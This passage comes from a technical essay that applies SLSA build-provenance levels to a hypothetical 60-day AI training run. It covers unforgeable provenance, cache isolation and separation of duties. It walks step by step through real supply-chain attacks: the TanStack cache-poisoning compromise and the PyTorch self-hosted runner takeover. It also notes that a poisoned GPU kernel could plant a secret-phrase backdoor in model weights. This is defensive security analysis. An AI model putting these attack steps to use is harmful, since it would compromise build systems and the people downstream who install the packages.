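In the hypothetical 60-day run, the training program has root access, meaning full administrative control, on all 128 machines. SLSA allows this because its model lets tenants change the build environment however they like. But the program can then access any signing key or identity token stored on those machines, as well as the log files.

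The control plane therefore has to run elsewhere. For this cluster, it would include the scheduler, the service that accepts job requests, and the parts of the storage system that record what goes in and out. The table shows what these components could establish if the tenant had no control over them. The container image is the package containing the training program and its libraries.

| Fact about the run | How the control plane could establish it | What would remain unknown |
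|---|---|---|
| Submitted configuration and code version | It receives each job request, including the requests for restarts | Whether the program followed the configuration |
| Digest of the container image | It selects the image that the machines must start | What the program downloaded or changed after starting |
| Machines used, start and stop times | It assigns the machines and takes them back | What the GPUs computed in between |
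| Digests of checkpoints and final weights | The storage service computes them when files arrive | How the program arrived at those numbers |
| Data used for training | It can log which files the storage service sent out | Which examples the program trained on, and whether it got others elsewhere |
| Loss curve, the record of the model's error over time | It can only repeat the job's report | Whether the figures are real |
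| Learning rate and other settings during the run | It can only repeat the job's report, once the program has started | Whether somebody changed them in memory |

Some of the first few rows are less reliable than they appear. Clusters commonly run a small agent program on each machine to start containers and report on them. If the training program has root on the machine itself, it can alter the agent, and after that the agent's reports are no more trustworthy than the program's own. The scheduler still has its own record of the image it requested and when it assigned and released the machines.

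The control plane could record the lower learning rate from day 20 because the engineer restarted the job with a new request. But many training programs could make the same change without stopping, for example by rereading a settings file every few minutes. If an engineer edited that file, the control plane would have nothing to record. In both cases, the jump in the error that led to the change appears only in the job's own logs.

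The control plane can record the dataset more reliably if the job request includes the digest of a manifest that lists every data file with its own digest. The manifest's digest is then an external parameter, so the control plane records it and the tenant's steps can't alter it. The storage service can check each file against the manifest before sending it to the training machines. This would show that the approved files reached the job, though not that the program used them all or used nothing else. Without such a check, the provenance could meet L3 even if its list of data files came from the training program itself.

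A platform has little reason to rely on the output-digest exception for model weights. A model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes. At one gigabyte per second, the storage service could compute its digest in about a quarter of an hour, a negligible addition to a 60-day run. The digest would prove that the job stored this file, but not that it trained the model, because the program could have copied finished weights from somewhere else. The hourly checkpoints would make the training harder to fake, but they also come from the job.

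Signing a job's reports does not prevent them from being false. Tekton has a design in which each build task gets a workload identity and signs its results so that Chains can verify them, but its documentation describes the feature as not yet functional. If it worked, it would show that nobody had altered the results between the task and Chains. Applied to training, the same method could show that a loss curve came from a particular job, but a job programmed to invent a curve could sign it just as easily.

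SLSA's post on the TanStack attack describes this limit: "The boundary of observability is the boundary of the trust context." For training, the sensible response is to have the control plane sign only what it observed, and have the job sign its loss curve and settings in a separate attestation under its own identity. Consumers may still find the job's attestation useful for debugging or research, as long as nobody presents it as unforgeable.

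### Whether the length of the build matters

The requirement for unforgeable provenance covers who holds the secrets and who fills in the provenance fields. A platform can keep both out of the tenant's control as well for a 60-day job as for a five-minute one. The added time matters less for training, since even the 90 seconds in Mishaev's slower case would be negligible compared with a single restart. Mishaev advises teams to move signing out of the job before they attempt hermetic builds. That order makes sense for training too, because moving signing requires few changes to the training program.

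A long run makes the requirement harder to meet. Malicious code in papertrim's build has a few minutes to reach the signing secrets, while malicious code in the training job has two months and 128 machines. The control plane also has to preserve its record of day 1 until day 60, through its own software updates and all 20 restarts, without letting the tenant edit it. It could reduce the risk of the record being lost or altered by signing a statement at the end of each segment.

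The bigger difference is how much the unforgeable part covers. Papertrim's repository and tag determine most of what ends up in the package, and the control plane records both. For a training run, the same protection covers what the team requested and which file came out, but much of what happened in between is recorded only by the job itself. This limit doesn't depend on how long the training takes.

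## Isolation between builds: fresh environments and poisoned caches

Build L3 requires isolation as well as unforgeable provenance. Without isolation, a platform could protect its signing key perfectly and still sign an accurate record of a build that another job had tampered with. SLSA requires build steps to run "free of unintended external influence", meaning that the build itself must have requested any outside influence. A library that papertrim's build downloads meets this condition, but a doctored compiler that an earlier job left on the machine does not.

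The rule applies even between two builds of the same project. Papertrim's volunteers own both a nightly test build and the release build, but the test build uses whatever new versions of its dependencies appeared that day, so nothing from it should reach a release.

### The five guarantees

The platform has to guarantee that:

- a build cannot get at the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance
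- two builds that overlap in time cannot influence each other, for example by altering each other's memory on a shared machine
- a build cannot leave behind anything that affects the environment of a later build, so each build needs an ephemeral environment, one that the platform creates for that build and never reuses
- a build cannot put a false entry into a cache that another build uses, an attack called cache poisoning
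- the platform opens no service that allows remote influence on a build, unless the provenance lists every such interaction as an external parameter.

These guarantees apply only to the platform, so a build may still send work outside the platform's trust boundary, to a remote service or a company's own machine.

Hosted services usually provide an ephemeral environment by starting a virtual machine from a clean image and destroying it afterwards. What counts as fresh is less clear when builds share storage. The security company Fluid Attacks discloses in *SLSA compliance* that builds on some of its machines share a persistent store with earlier builds, so each new environment contains some old files. The store belongs to Nix, a package manager that limits what one build can leave for the next by running each build without access to the network or the rest of the file system. Training clusters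 have the same problem on a much larger scale.

### How one build can poison another's cache

A build cache keeps files that one build downloaded or computed so that later builds can skip the work. Each entry has a key that later builds use to find it. The typical key in GitHub's *cache action usage* combines the name of the operating system with a digest of the lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency. When papertrim's build runs, it computes this key, finds the entry from last time and unpacks the libraries. If the volunteers update a dependency, the lock file and the key both change, and the build starts a new entry.

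The cache key identifies the expected files, but it comes from the inputs rather than the stored files, and GitHub neither signs nor verifies the files' contents. A job that can write an entry under the right key can therefore choose code that a later job will run.

GitHub limits cache access by branch. A run can restore entries from its own branch and from the default branch, usually called main, but not from sibling branches. An ordinary pull request run can save entries only for that pull request. Entries on main are the most valuable to an attacker because runs on every branch can restore them and releases often run on main.

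Nobody can change an existing entry, so the first job to fill a key sets its contents for as long as the entry lasts. *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests*, published by the build-tool maker Nx, describes the same race in caches kept in ordinary cloud storage. If a pull request and the main branch have identical source files, their builds compute the same key, and whichever finishes first supplies the cached files for both. Encrypting the cache doesn't help, because the attacker's build creates the bad file before it is encrypted.

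A cache can also return the wrong artifact without an attacker. Nx's *can you trust your build cache* gives an example in which a project's configuration loads a plugin from a folder outside the project that nobody has declared as an input. Editing the plugin changes the output but not the cache key, so the same key can refer to two different artifacts. SLSA recommends keeping caches separate between runs and, ideally, computing the key from every input, including the inputs of inputs.

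A digest of the stored files is a safer cache key, because the build can recompute it before using the files. This works for a downloaded library whose digest is already in the lock file, but not for computed results, because the correct digest isn't available until the build has done the work the cache was meant to avoid.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, two per package, at about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Tanner Linsley wrote TanStack's account of the attack the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attacker stole no npm password. The project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), adds that nobody had modified the release workflow.

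The attack began that morning, when the attacker opened a pull request, supposedly to simplify part of the build. TanStack's normal pull request tests did not run, because GitHub required a maintainer to approve them first. But a second workflow, which measured how a change would affect package size, used a trigger that skips this approval and runs in the main repository's context. This workflow ran the attacker's program when it built the proposed code.

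At 11:29 GitHub saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry on the main branch, under the key that the release workflow would look up next. Two minutes later the attacker changed the pull request to show no modified files, closed it and deleted its branch, but the cache entry remained.

Nothing visible happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned entry as part of its normal setup, and the attacker's code took the job's identity token and published the first batch directly to npm. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the packages were already on npm. Another merge at 19:16 started a second release run, which restored the same entry and published the second batch.

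The malware stole cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials from anyone who installed the packages. It also looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. It also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment.

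An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch. TanStack had no alerts of its own. Linsley thinks the attacker recombined published techniques, although InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) called the attack sophisticated. Adnan Khan had documented this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, and the code for taking the token was copied from a script used in a March 2025 attack. Linsley also thinks TanStack was lucky, because an attacker who had not broken the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

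### Which boundary failed at each stage

The attack needed three separate failures.

Code from an outsider should not have run with the repository's privileges. Whoever wrote the size-measuring workflow saw this danger and tried to give the job read-only permissions. But that restriction did not cover the cache, because GitHub's cache tool saves entries with a separate internal token. This stage is outside SLSA's scope, since SLSA does not cover whether a project has configured its triggers safely.

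The cache entry should not have passed from an untrusted job to a release job, but GitHub's design allowed it because both jobs used the main branch's cache. This broke SLSA's guarantee against false cache entries. SLSA also counts it as a failure of the guarantee against persistence, even though GitHub's hosted runners start each job on a new virtual machine. Soon after starting, the release job's machine unpacked files that the attacker had prepared on another machine.

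The release job's code was able to reach the identity token, which broke the guarantee about platform secrets. But keeping the cache clean mattered more in this attack than protecting the token, because even without the token, the poisoned tools could have altered the packages during the build, and the normal publishing step would then have released them.

When Linsley wrote the postmortem, nobody had yet checked the logs to confirm that the size-measuring workflow had called the cache tool, and this was still listed as an open question. But SLSA's analysis treats the cache as the established route.

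### Why the provenance was not Build L3

The malicious packages carried attestations with valid signatures and the correct repository, workflow and branch. Several reports described these as valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, a description SLSA rightly rejects. A build level describes the platform, so a valid signature can't raise it. The platform allowed cache poisoning, which L3 forbids. SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at L2, which does not require isolation between builds.

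The mistake is easy to make because the verifier takes the level from its own roots of trust, not from the attestation. If those roots list GitHub's ordinary release jobs as L3, the verifier will report L3 for the TanStack malware.

SLSA also claims that a platform meeting L3 would have prevented the cache poisoning. This is true almost by definition, because L3 requires platforms to prevent it, but platforms that call themselves L3 may not do so. GitHub recommends using a reusable workflow to reach L3. That would not have prevented the poisoning if the reusable workflow had built the packages and restored the same cache. If the workflow had only done the signing, it would have signed a poisoned package's digest just as it would a clean one's.

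Checking for the expected builder would not have helped consumers either, because the packages did come from that builder. SLSA points out that both release runs ended in failure, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that combination is a cruder check, but it could have caught the attack within minutes. Standard provenance verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

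### GitHub's cache controls in 2026

GitHub changed the default six weeks later, on 26 June. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job now gets read-only access to the cache if it runs in the context of the default branch and somebody who is not a collaborator on the repository could have triggered it. Such a job can still restore entries, but if it tries to save one, the save fails with a warning and the job continues.

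This protection would have stopped the TanStack attacker at 11:29, because the size-measuring workflow met both conditions. Projects get it automatically, which is probably its best feature.

It does not meet SLSA's guarantee, though, because jobs that start on a schedule or after a push to main can still write to the shared cache. Suppose papertrim's nightly test build installs a compromised library. The library's code can write a false entry to the cache, and the next release build can restore it, so one build poisons another even though no outsider triggered either.

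In September GitHub added a setting called cache-mode, which it describes as a way to give each workflow or job only the cache access it needs. In *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (2026), Gooding connects the setting to the recent compromises. Papertrim's volunteers should be able to use it to stop the nightly build from writing entries that the release build reads, but they have to know about it and turn it on. LeMagIT writes in *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) that GitHub's new defenses in general will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use them.

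For a small project, it is simpler not to restore a cache in the release build. This would add a few minutes to each Papertrim release.

### State that outlives a training job

A training cluster can't give up stored state so easily. Its machines go from one job to the next, often with files still on their disks, and it keeps several kinds of data to save the next job time. The table shows how four of them measure up against SLSA's guarantees. Compiled kernels are small GPU programs that training software often compiles on first use and then keeps on disk.

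| What persists | Platform secrets | Overlapping jobs | Later jobs | False cache entries | Unrecorded remote influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | At risk if a job with root can read the credentials of the cluster's own software | Low risk if each job gets whole machines and a separate part of the network | Fails unless the platform reinstalls the machine | Depends on what is left on its disks | At risk if an earlier job left a program that accepts commands |
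| Compiled kernels | No direct risk | Fails if two jobs share the folder | Fails if the next job reuses them unchecked | Fails, because the key usually describes the source and not the compiled result | No direct risk |
| Local dataset copies | No direct risk | Low risk on machines that one job has to itself | Fails unless something checks the files | Passes if the platform checks each file against a known digest | No direct risk |
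| Shared file system | At risk if anybody stores keys there | Fails if other jobs can write to the same folders | Fails for the same reason | Fails for any cache that other jobs can write to | At risk if people can edit files that a running job rereads |

In the invented 60-day run, the training program has root on all 128 machines, and the previous job probably did too. Either could leave a program behind for the next job. The platform therefore has to reinstall each machine from a clean image before each new job, but this would not remove malicious firmware, the software built into the hardware.

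Reinstalling machines is easier to justify for a long run. If reinstalling all 128 in parallel took an hour, it would add 0.07% to a 60-day run, whereas an hour's preparation would be far too long for papertrim's five-minute build. Repeating it at all 20 restarts would take 20 hours, or 1.4% of the run, but this shouldn't be necessary. After a failure, most of the machines have been running the same job all along, so only the replacements need reinstalling, and the cluster can keep a few reinstalled spares ready.

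Giving each job whole machines also mostly prevents one build from altering another's memory, which is an example SLSA gives. But many training networks let one machine write directly into another's memory, because this is faster than sending messages through the operating system. The platform has to divide the network so that machines can do this only within a job.

Compiled kernels come closest to the TanStack case. Training software typically looks up a compiled kernel by a key computed from the source code, compiler version and GPU type. If the cache folder is in a user's home directory on a shared file system, any of that user's other jobs can put a false kernel there. The GPUs would then run the false kernel, even though the training code would look correct to a reviewer and every digest in the provenance could be right.

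To fix this, the run can start with its own empty kernel folder, compile everything once, and reuse the results for the next 60 days. Compilation might take minutes or, at worst, a few hours. Alternatively, a separate L3 build can compile the kernels in advance and put them in the container image, whose digest the control plane already records.

Each training machine may keep part of the dataset on its own disk to avoid downloading it again. Since the correct contents are known in advance, the platform can check every file against the dataset manifest. It should do this as the job reads the file, because a file that passes a check on day 1 could change by day 30. The training program could check the files itself, and that would protect an honest run in practice, but SLSA requires the platform to provide the guarantee.

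Shared file systems are the hardest to fix, because people use them so that jobs can share files. Code, datasets, checkpoints and kernel caches often sit side by side, and one research group may have write access to all of them. A platform could mount the inputs as read-only snapshots and give each run a private folder for its outputs. Researchers would probably find this annoying during everyday experiments, so a company could reasonably apply it only to runs whose weights it intends to release.

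### The identical-output rule in training

SLSA bans cache poisoning and requires a build's output to be identical whether or not the build uses the cache. The papertrim volunteers could test this by running the build both ways and comparing digests, provided that the build is reproducible.

Training usually fails this test even when the cache hasn't been poisoned. Two runs with the same inputs can give slightly different weights even without a cache, for example because the GPUs add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A run with a cache therefore can't be expected to match a run without one. The comparison would also take another 1.5 million GPU-hours. SLSA suggests defending against TanStack-style attacks by having an independent party rebuild the package on separate infrastructure and compare the results, but the same variation between runs rules this out for training.

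A weaker rule would allow small differences, so that a cached run passes if it differs from an uncached run by no more than two uncached runs differ from each other. This is a reasonable test for bugs but a poor one for attacks, because a poisoned kernel could make the model respond to a single secret phrase, and the model's test scores might stay well within the normal range.

A better approach is to apply the rule to each cache entry instead of the final weights. Under this weaker rule, any file the run restores from the cache must be one that an honest computation could have produced from the inputs behind its cache key. If every step is deterministic, only one such file exists for each key, so the output is identical with or without the cache, as SLSA requires. If some steps vary, the final weights may vary too, but an honest run without the cache could still have produced them.

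This works only if the key covers every input. A kernel key that left out a compiler setting would have the same fault as the undeclared plugin folder, because files from different computations would share a key.

The platform also needs a way to tell whether a file belongs to G(k):

- For a dataset file, it can compare digests, because only one file is correct.
- For a kernel from a deterministic compiler, it can compile the source again in a clean environment and compare the results.
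- For anything that varies from run to run, it has to rely on where the file came from. It should accept the file only if the current run made it or an isolated build made it from the same inputs, and if no other job could write to it afterwards.

Some software tunes kernels by timing several versions and keeping the fastest, so two uncompromised jobs can choose different versions. An attacker who could pick freely among the valid choices would still have some influence over the run, so a file should not be accepted just because it is plausible.

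Like SLSA's version, this rule is meant to let a cache change how long a build takes without letting another build change the result. A verifier can easily check SLSA's version from outside by comparing two files, but for this rule has to trust the assessment of the platform.

### Whether a checkpoint is a cache entry or a dependency

A checkpoint resembles a cache entry because it saves work. If a training run fails on day 30 and its checkpoints are lost, the team can restart from day 1 and should end up with much the same model a month late. If a checkpoint is treated as a cache entry, tampering with it is cache poisoning, and there is no particular reason to list it in the provenance.

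It also looks like a dependency. It is an artifact with a digest, the run fetches it on restart, and everything afterwards depends on it.

The team can treat a checkpoint as a cache if deleting it and running again from the recorded inputs would produce an equivalent model. The checkpoints used in the 18 restarts that follow failures meet this condition because the code, settings and data are the same before and after each restart.

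The checkpoints in the other two restarts can't be cache entries, because they carry information that is nowhere in the new configuration. On day 20 the engineer lowers the learning rate and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. A fresh run with the new configuration would use the lower rate from the beginning and produce a different model. On day 41 the team removes corrupt files from the dataset, but the checkpoint comes from a model that has already trained on some of them. No run on the cleaned dataset alone would reproduce it. The team could avoid this problem by writing down the full history, such as "the old rate until this step, then the new one", and recording it as an input.

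It seems best to treat every checkpoint that the run resumes from as a dependency, including the 18 that would pass as cache entries. Repeating weeks of training to find out whether a checkpoint is genuine is impractical, while recording the checkpoints as dependencies adds only 20 digests to the run's provenance. Checking the digests is also quick. A five-terabyte checkpoint divided among 128 machines comes to about 39 gigabytes each, which takes about 40 seconds to check at one gigabyte per second.

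Even if SLSA counts each segment of a restarted training run as a separate build, the guarantee against persistence doesn't rule out carrying the training state from one segment to the next, because isolation allows any influence that the build specifically requested. A restart request that names a checkpoint by its digest meets this condition. A program that loads the newest file in a shared folder does not, because anyone who can write to the folder can control which file it loads. The digest should be among the external parameters, since L3 allows the list of dependencies to be incomplete.

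A matching digest shows that nobody changed the checkpoint after the storage service received it, but not that the earlier training was sound. If another job tampered with the run on day 10, every later checkpoint is affected, even if each later segment was perfectly isolated. A verifier who wants assurance about the final weights therefore has to check all 21 segments, back to day 1.

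## Self-hosted runners and the separation of platform from user inside one organization

Unforgeable provenance and isolation both depend on a platform that its users don't control. This is easy to arrange on a public build service because the users and the operator work for different organizations. A company that trains models on its own cluster employs both the users and the operators, and it may also own the scheduler, the signing service and the training code.

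### What "hosted" means

Starting at Build L2, SLSA requires every build step to run on a hosted platform, on shared or dedicated infrastructure and never on an individual's workstation. Its three examples are GitHub Actions, Google Cloud Build and Travis CI. Outside companies run all three for their customers, so a reader could easily take "hosted" to mean "run by somebody else".

Under SLSA's definition, a company can run its own hosted build platform. SLSA allows a platform to serve only one software project, and it is intended partly for teams that write software for their own company. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), uses "hosted" for Google's internal build service. The cluster in the hypothetical 60-day training run can therefore meet the requirement.

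L2 requires every build step to run on a hosted platform rather than on an individual's workstation. If a researcher copies the final weights to a desktop computer, converts them to the release format there and publishes the result, the released file falls short of L2, even though the 60 days of training met it.

### Who has to meet the requirements when a project brings its own machine

A self-hosted runner is a machine that a project attaches to somebody else's build service. With GitHub Actions, for example, GitHub sends the job and the project's machine runs it. Projects often do this because they need hardware that the service doesn't offer. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* lists only a common operating system, GitHub's runner program, enough computing power for the job and a connection of at least 70 kilobits per second, so a volunteer's laptop would qualify.

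Self-hosted runners make it harder to say what the platform is. According to SLSA's *Frequently asked questions*, the requirements apply to every system that informs the provenance and everything those systems rely on. What counts as the platform depends on who writes the provenance.

If the build service writes the provenance and only calls the runner for individual tasks, SLSA's requirements apply only to the service. For example, Papertrim's build might run on a hosted service and send one file to the volunteers' own machine for compilation. SLSA sets no requirements for that machine because it contributes nothing to the provenance.

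If the runner writes the provenance, all the requirements apply to the runner, not to the service that sent the job. A volunteer's laptop could then reach only L1. A company's server could reach L3, but only if the company kept the signing secrets away from the build steps and gave each build a fresh environment.

If GitHub and the organization hosting the runner both help produce the provenance, the SLSA requirements apply to both. In GitHub's standard attestation step on a self-hosted runner, GitHub issues the identity token, and the runner fetches it, writes the provenance and signs it. A build step with root access to the runner could take the token, however well GitHub protects its own systems.

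If a company treats its training cluster as the build platform, it can't use the exemption for runners that only perform tasks. The 128 machines are then the build environment, and L3's isolation rules apply to them directly. But the company could call something else the platform.

### Builds that call a machine outside the platform

Build L3 allows a build to call a self-hosted runner or remote service outside the platform's trust boundary, because the build itself initiates that influence.

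This permission is in some tension with the rule that every build step must be hosted. The most sensible reading is that the call is a build step, the outside machine's work is not, and whatever the machine returns is a dependency. The provenance can show that the platform ran papertrim's steps and that they produced a particular file, but not how the outside machine made its part. It might omit the machine entirely, since L3 requires only a best effort at listing dependencies.

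For training, this leaves a large loophole. Suppose the company uses a small job on a hosted L3 service to submit the training configuration to its own cluster. Sixty days later, a second job on the service fetches the finished weights and publishes them. The weights now have L3 provenance, although all 1.5 million GPU-hours took place outside the platform. The provenance is unforged and accurate, but a verifier who checked only the level would miss that it describes a job that downloaded a file.

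It would be more accurate for the cluster to issue its own provenance for the weights, at whatever level its controls justify. The hosted job could then list the weights and their digest as a dependency, and a verifier could follow that link to find the level that applied to the training.

### The PyTorch runners

PyTorch is a widely used framework for training models, and its tests need GPUs and other special hardware. In 2023 the project ran many of these tests on self-hosted runners that it reused across jobs.

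In the summer of 2023, Adnan Khan found a general way to attack self-hosted runners and tried it first on GitHub itself. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes how he gained access that would very likely have let an attacker add malicious code to all the images from which GitHub's hosted runners start. GitHub paid a $20,000 reward. Although each job got a fresh hosted runner, a weakness in a self-hosted runner could have compromised all of them.

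Khan and John Stawinski, a researcher at the security company Praetorian, then used the method on PyTorch. They reported the weakness to Meta in August 2023, and Stawinski published the details in early 2024. The attack went as follows:

1. They corrected a typo in PyTorch's documentation. Once a maintainer had accepted the change, they counted as contributors, and GitHub's default settings let their later pull requests run workflows without approval.
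2. They opened a draft pull request with an altered workflow. It ran their script on three self-hosted runners and installed a second copy of GitHub's own runner program on each, connected to a private GitHub organization that they controlled.
3. The job ended, but nobody wiped the machines, so the second runner program kept running and accepting commands.
4. They waited for a regular PyTorch job with more privileges to arrive on the same machine, then read its GitHub token from a configuration file.
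5. With stolen tokens, they started another workflow containing their code on a GitHub-hosted machine. It gave them two access tokens that covered more than 93 repositories. A similar step gave them cloud storage keys that could upload PyTorch releases.

Anyone with one accepted contribution could have done the same. As SecurityWeek notes, a runner set up with the default steps is not ephemeral, so the attacker keeps access after the job ends. The last step is also worrying because the secrets were never on the self-hosted machines, but a job on a less secure machine had enough authority to start a job on a more secure one.

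The researchers changed the title of a PyTorch release to prove their access and published no malicious code. By October, Meta considered the problem fixed. Stawinski had recommended that a maintainer approve every outside contributor's workflows, but PyTorch initially chose other controls.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6, requires approval for pull requests from people who aren't members of the project. Its rules for releases are stricter, and each release build must run on a machine that a cloud provider allocates for that build and takes back afterwards. Release builds can't use shared caches, which makes them much slower. PyTorch keeps the credentials for uploading to the main package indexes out of its repository secrets, so publishing takes an extra manual step.

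The policy still allows PyTorch to reuse some test machines, with a warning that an attacker could gain remote access to them. The project therefore avoids relying on repository secrets and doesn't publish what those tests build. This seems a reasonable compromise for tests, but it doesn't help with training, because a release run has to train on the scarce GPUs and can't move that work to a cheap disposable machine.

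### Single-use runners

GitHub recommends ephemeral runners for projects that automatically add and remove machines. When the owner registers a runner as ephemeral, GitHub assigns it only one job and then removes it from the list of available runners. The owner is responsible for wiping the machine, and GitHub warns in its security guidance that reusing hardware for these runners can expose information from earlier jobs. GitHub's term "ephemeral" refers to the runner's registration, and the environment is ephemeral in SLSA's sense only if the owner cleans it up.

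According to GitHub, destroying a runner after each job isn't enough, because an ordinary runner might receive a second job before it is destroyed. That job could read secrets from the first job's command line.

The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, generally recommends against using self-hosted runners with public repositories. Private repositories carry a similar risk because, as GitHub points out, people with read access can generally open a pull request and compromise the runner. At an AI company, those people could include every researcher and anyone who has stolen a researcher's account.

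Stolen accounts are a realistic concern. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (September 2026) describes attackers who steal keys, access tokens and active login sessions from developers' computers. They also target security scanners and AI development tools, because these often have high privileges in build pipelines.

### What a company has to keep separate

Inside one company, the tenants are the researchers who define training runs, and the administrators are the people who maintain the cluster. A person who does both jobs is a tenant who can alter the provenance, so it is hard to argue that the platform resists forgery by tenants.

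The company therefore has to separate the people and accounts that run the platform from those that use it. The table lists four kinds of access that matter for the hypothetical run. A service account represents a program instead of a person.

| What to separate | What one person could do otherwise | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the scheduler, storage and machines | Submit a run, then edit the scheduler's record of its configuration | Nobody administers the cluster and also submits release runs. A second person approves privileged access, and a log records it |
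| Service accounts | Start a private job under the release run's account and save different weights in its output folder | Only approved release jobs can use that account, and researchers can't log in to it |
| Changes to the scheduler | Add code that records the wrong dataset for certain runs, without stealing a key | Somebody outside the requesting team reviews every change to its code and settings |
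| Access to the signing service | Ask the service to sign a false statement | Only the control plane's own service account can request signatures, and different people administer the signing service |

Access to the training network needs to be limited too. PyTorch warns that its tools for training across several machines have no access control, for performance reasons, and that they accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work they receive. Anyone who can reach the network could therefore run code inside the job without an administrator's account. Separate accounts will achieve little if every office laptop can connect to the 128 machines.

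The engineer who lowers the learning rate on day 20 may also be on call for the cluster, and so be both a user and an administrator of the platform. Logging in as an administrator and editing a file may then be quicker than submitting a new job request. The edit is innocent and has the same effect on the model, but it may not be recorded in the provenance. A small team will find this overlap hard to avoid, since the people who understand the run best are often the ones who can repair the cluster.

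These rules aren't explicit requirements of Build L3. SLSA's guide to assessing platforms includes questions about privileged access but no passing score. Version 0.1 had requirements for approving, logging and auditing access to the platform. They may return in a separate track on operating platforms.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has run a system with this kind of separation for over a decade. Its Borg software assigns programs to machines and starts more than 4 billion containers a week (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025, *How Google Does It*). Binary Authorization for Borg decides which programs may start, and Google introduced it so that no single person could change its production code without approval.

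Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process:

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer approves it.
2. A build system that the engineers can't tamper with compiles the code and signs provenance for it.
3. Each service runs under its own identity, and a policy defines which code and settings may use that identity. Changing the policy also requires review.
4. When somebody submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. Only a job that passes receives the credentials for that identity and starts. The check applies even to people who have permission to run the service.
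5. At least once a day, an automated process checks the running jobs against the current policies and notifies the owners of any that don't comply.

In an emergency, an engineer can override the check at the start by giving a written reason. The system then saves a reference to the exact code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

A training run could use the same check at each of its 21 starts. The company would create an identity for release training and allow only reviewed code and settings to use it. Someone who stole a researcher's account could still submit jobs, but couldn't run unreviewed code or settings under the release identity. A second person would have to approve the lower learning rate on day 20 before the restart. If approval took an hour, the idle GPUs would waste 1,024 GPU-hours, about 0.07% of the run. The engineer could instead use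 the emergency override to restart immediately, which would leave a record for others to examine.

Google's experience is less helpful for everyday research. Most of its teams already shared one code repository, review process and build system, which made adoption easier. Google also makes an exception for iterative machine-learning development, because human review before each deployment doesn't suit that work. Google says it uses other controls there but doesn't describe them.

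A company could deal with this by giving experiments a looser policy than release runs. Google does something similar for services without sensitive data, where a policy may require only that people can trace the program to its source code. But an experiment sometimes turns out well enough to release. If its early segments ran under the looser policy, the final weights depend on those segments, and applying a strict policy to the last segment doesn't change that.

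Lees and Chuvakin recommend that one central team control the route to production, while other teams add their own checks. They also suggest storing the policy, the identities that may sign approvals, and the approvals in separate cloud projects. If each project had different administrators, a person who could approve a job could not change the rules for approving it.

### One employer on both sides

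A company employs everyone in these roles, however carefully it separates them. If its managers wanted to hide a dataset, they could order the administrators to change the record and the signing team to sign it. The signature would be valid, and an outsider would have no way to tell that the record had been changed.

This limit is acceptable under SLSA, which doesn't cover dishonest producers. Here it is meant to reduce insider risk within an organization that the user already trusts. SLSA describes use within one company as the easiest case, because no trust has to cross between organizations. The adversary is a single employee or someone with access to that employee's account. Google (2019) also counted attackers with stolen credentials as insider risk when it first published its design.

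Separating the platform from its users works well for the company itself. A lab with several hundred employees has reason to worry that one of them, or one infected laptop, could put a backdoor in its weights, and its management wants an accurate record. The protection is weaker if two employees cooperate, or if an outsider has infected several computers and so might control both the account that requests a change and the account that approves it. Two-factor authentication and well-protected administrator devices help against stolen accounts, but not against collusion.

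The answer is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the company trained on data it had promised to exclude. The company is then the suspected adversary, and separating its employees from each other doesn't make its provenance independent. Without outside checks, a regulator who relies on the company's L3 provenance is relying mainly on the company's word. An outside auditor could inspect the access lists, approval logs and emergency overrides, and SLSA suggests that customers can require third-party certification. Hardware evidence might reduce how much the auditor has to take on trust.

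## Hermetic and reproducible builds, and why SLSA dropped them

An outsider who doesn't trust a build platform can repeat the build elsewhere and compare the results. If papertrim 2.4.0 is byte-for-byte identical when built on two platforms with different owners, a dishonest administrator would have had to corrupt both in the same way. No current SLSA level requires this check. The old level 4 had rules on hermetic and reproducible builds that would have made the check easier, but v1.0 dropped that level.

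### Five properties that people confuse

Each example in the table has the property in its own row but lacks the one in the next row.

| Property | What it means | Example with papertrim |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nothing influences the build except what the build itself asked for | The build runs in a fresh virtual machine but installs the newest version of every library, whatever that is today |
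| Pinned dependencies | Every declared dependency has a fixed reference, ideally a digest | A lock file fixes every library, but a script also downloads a list of paper sizes that nobody declared |
| Hermetic | The build declares all its inputs in advance and runs without network access | The list is now a declared input and the network is off, but the packing step writes the current time into the file |
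| Reproducible | Repeating the build with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output | The packing step writes a fixed date, but only one platform has ever built the release |
| Verified reproducible | Two or more independent platforms have built the same file | A second, unrelated platform rebuilds the release and gets the same digest |

A build can have a later property without the earlier ones. For instance, Papertrim could be reproducible on a volunteer's laptop with no isolation. But a build that is hermetic in v0.1's sense always has pinned dependencies, because the definition requires them.

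Organizations also use the words differently. GitLab's *Reproducible Builds* calls a build hermetic if every input has an exact version number or digest, which is closer to what SLSA calls pinned.

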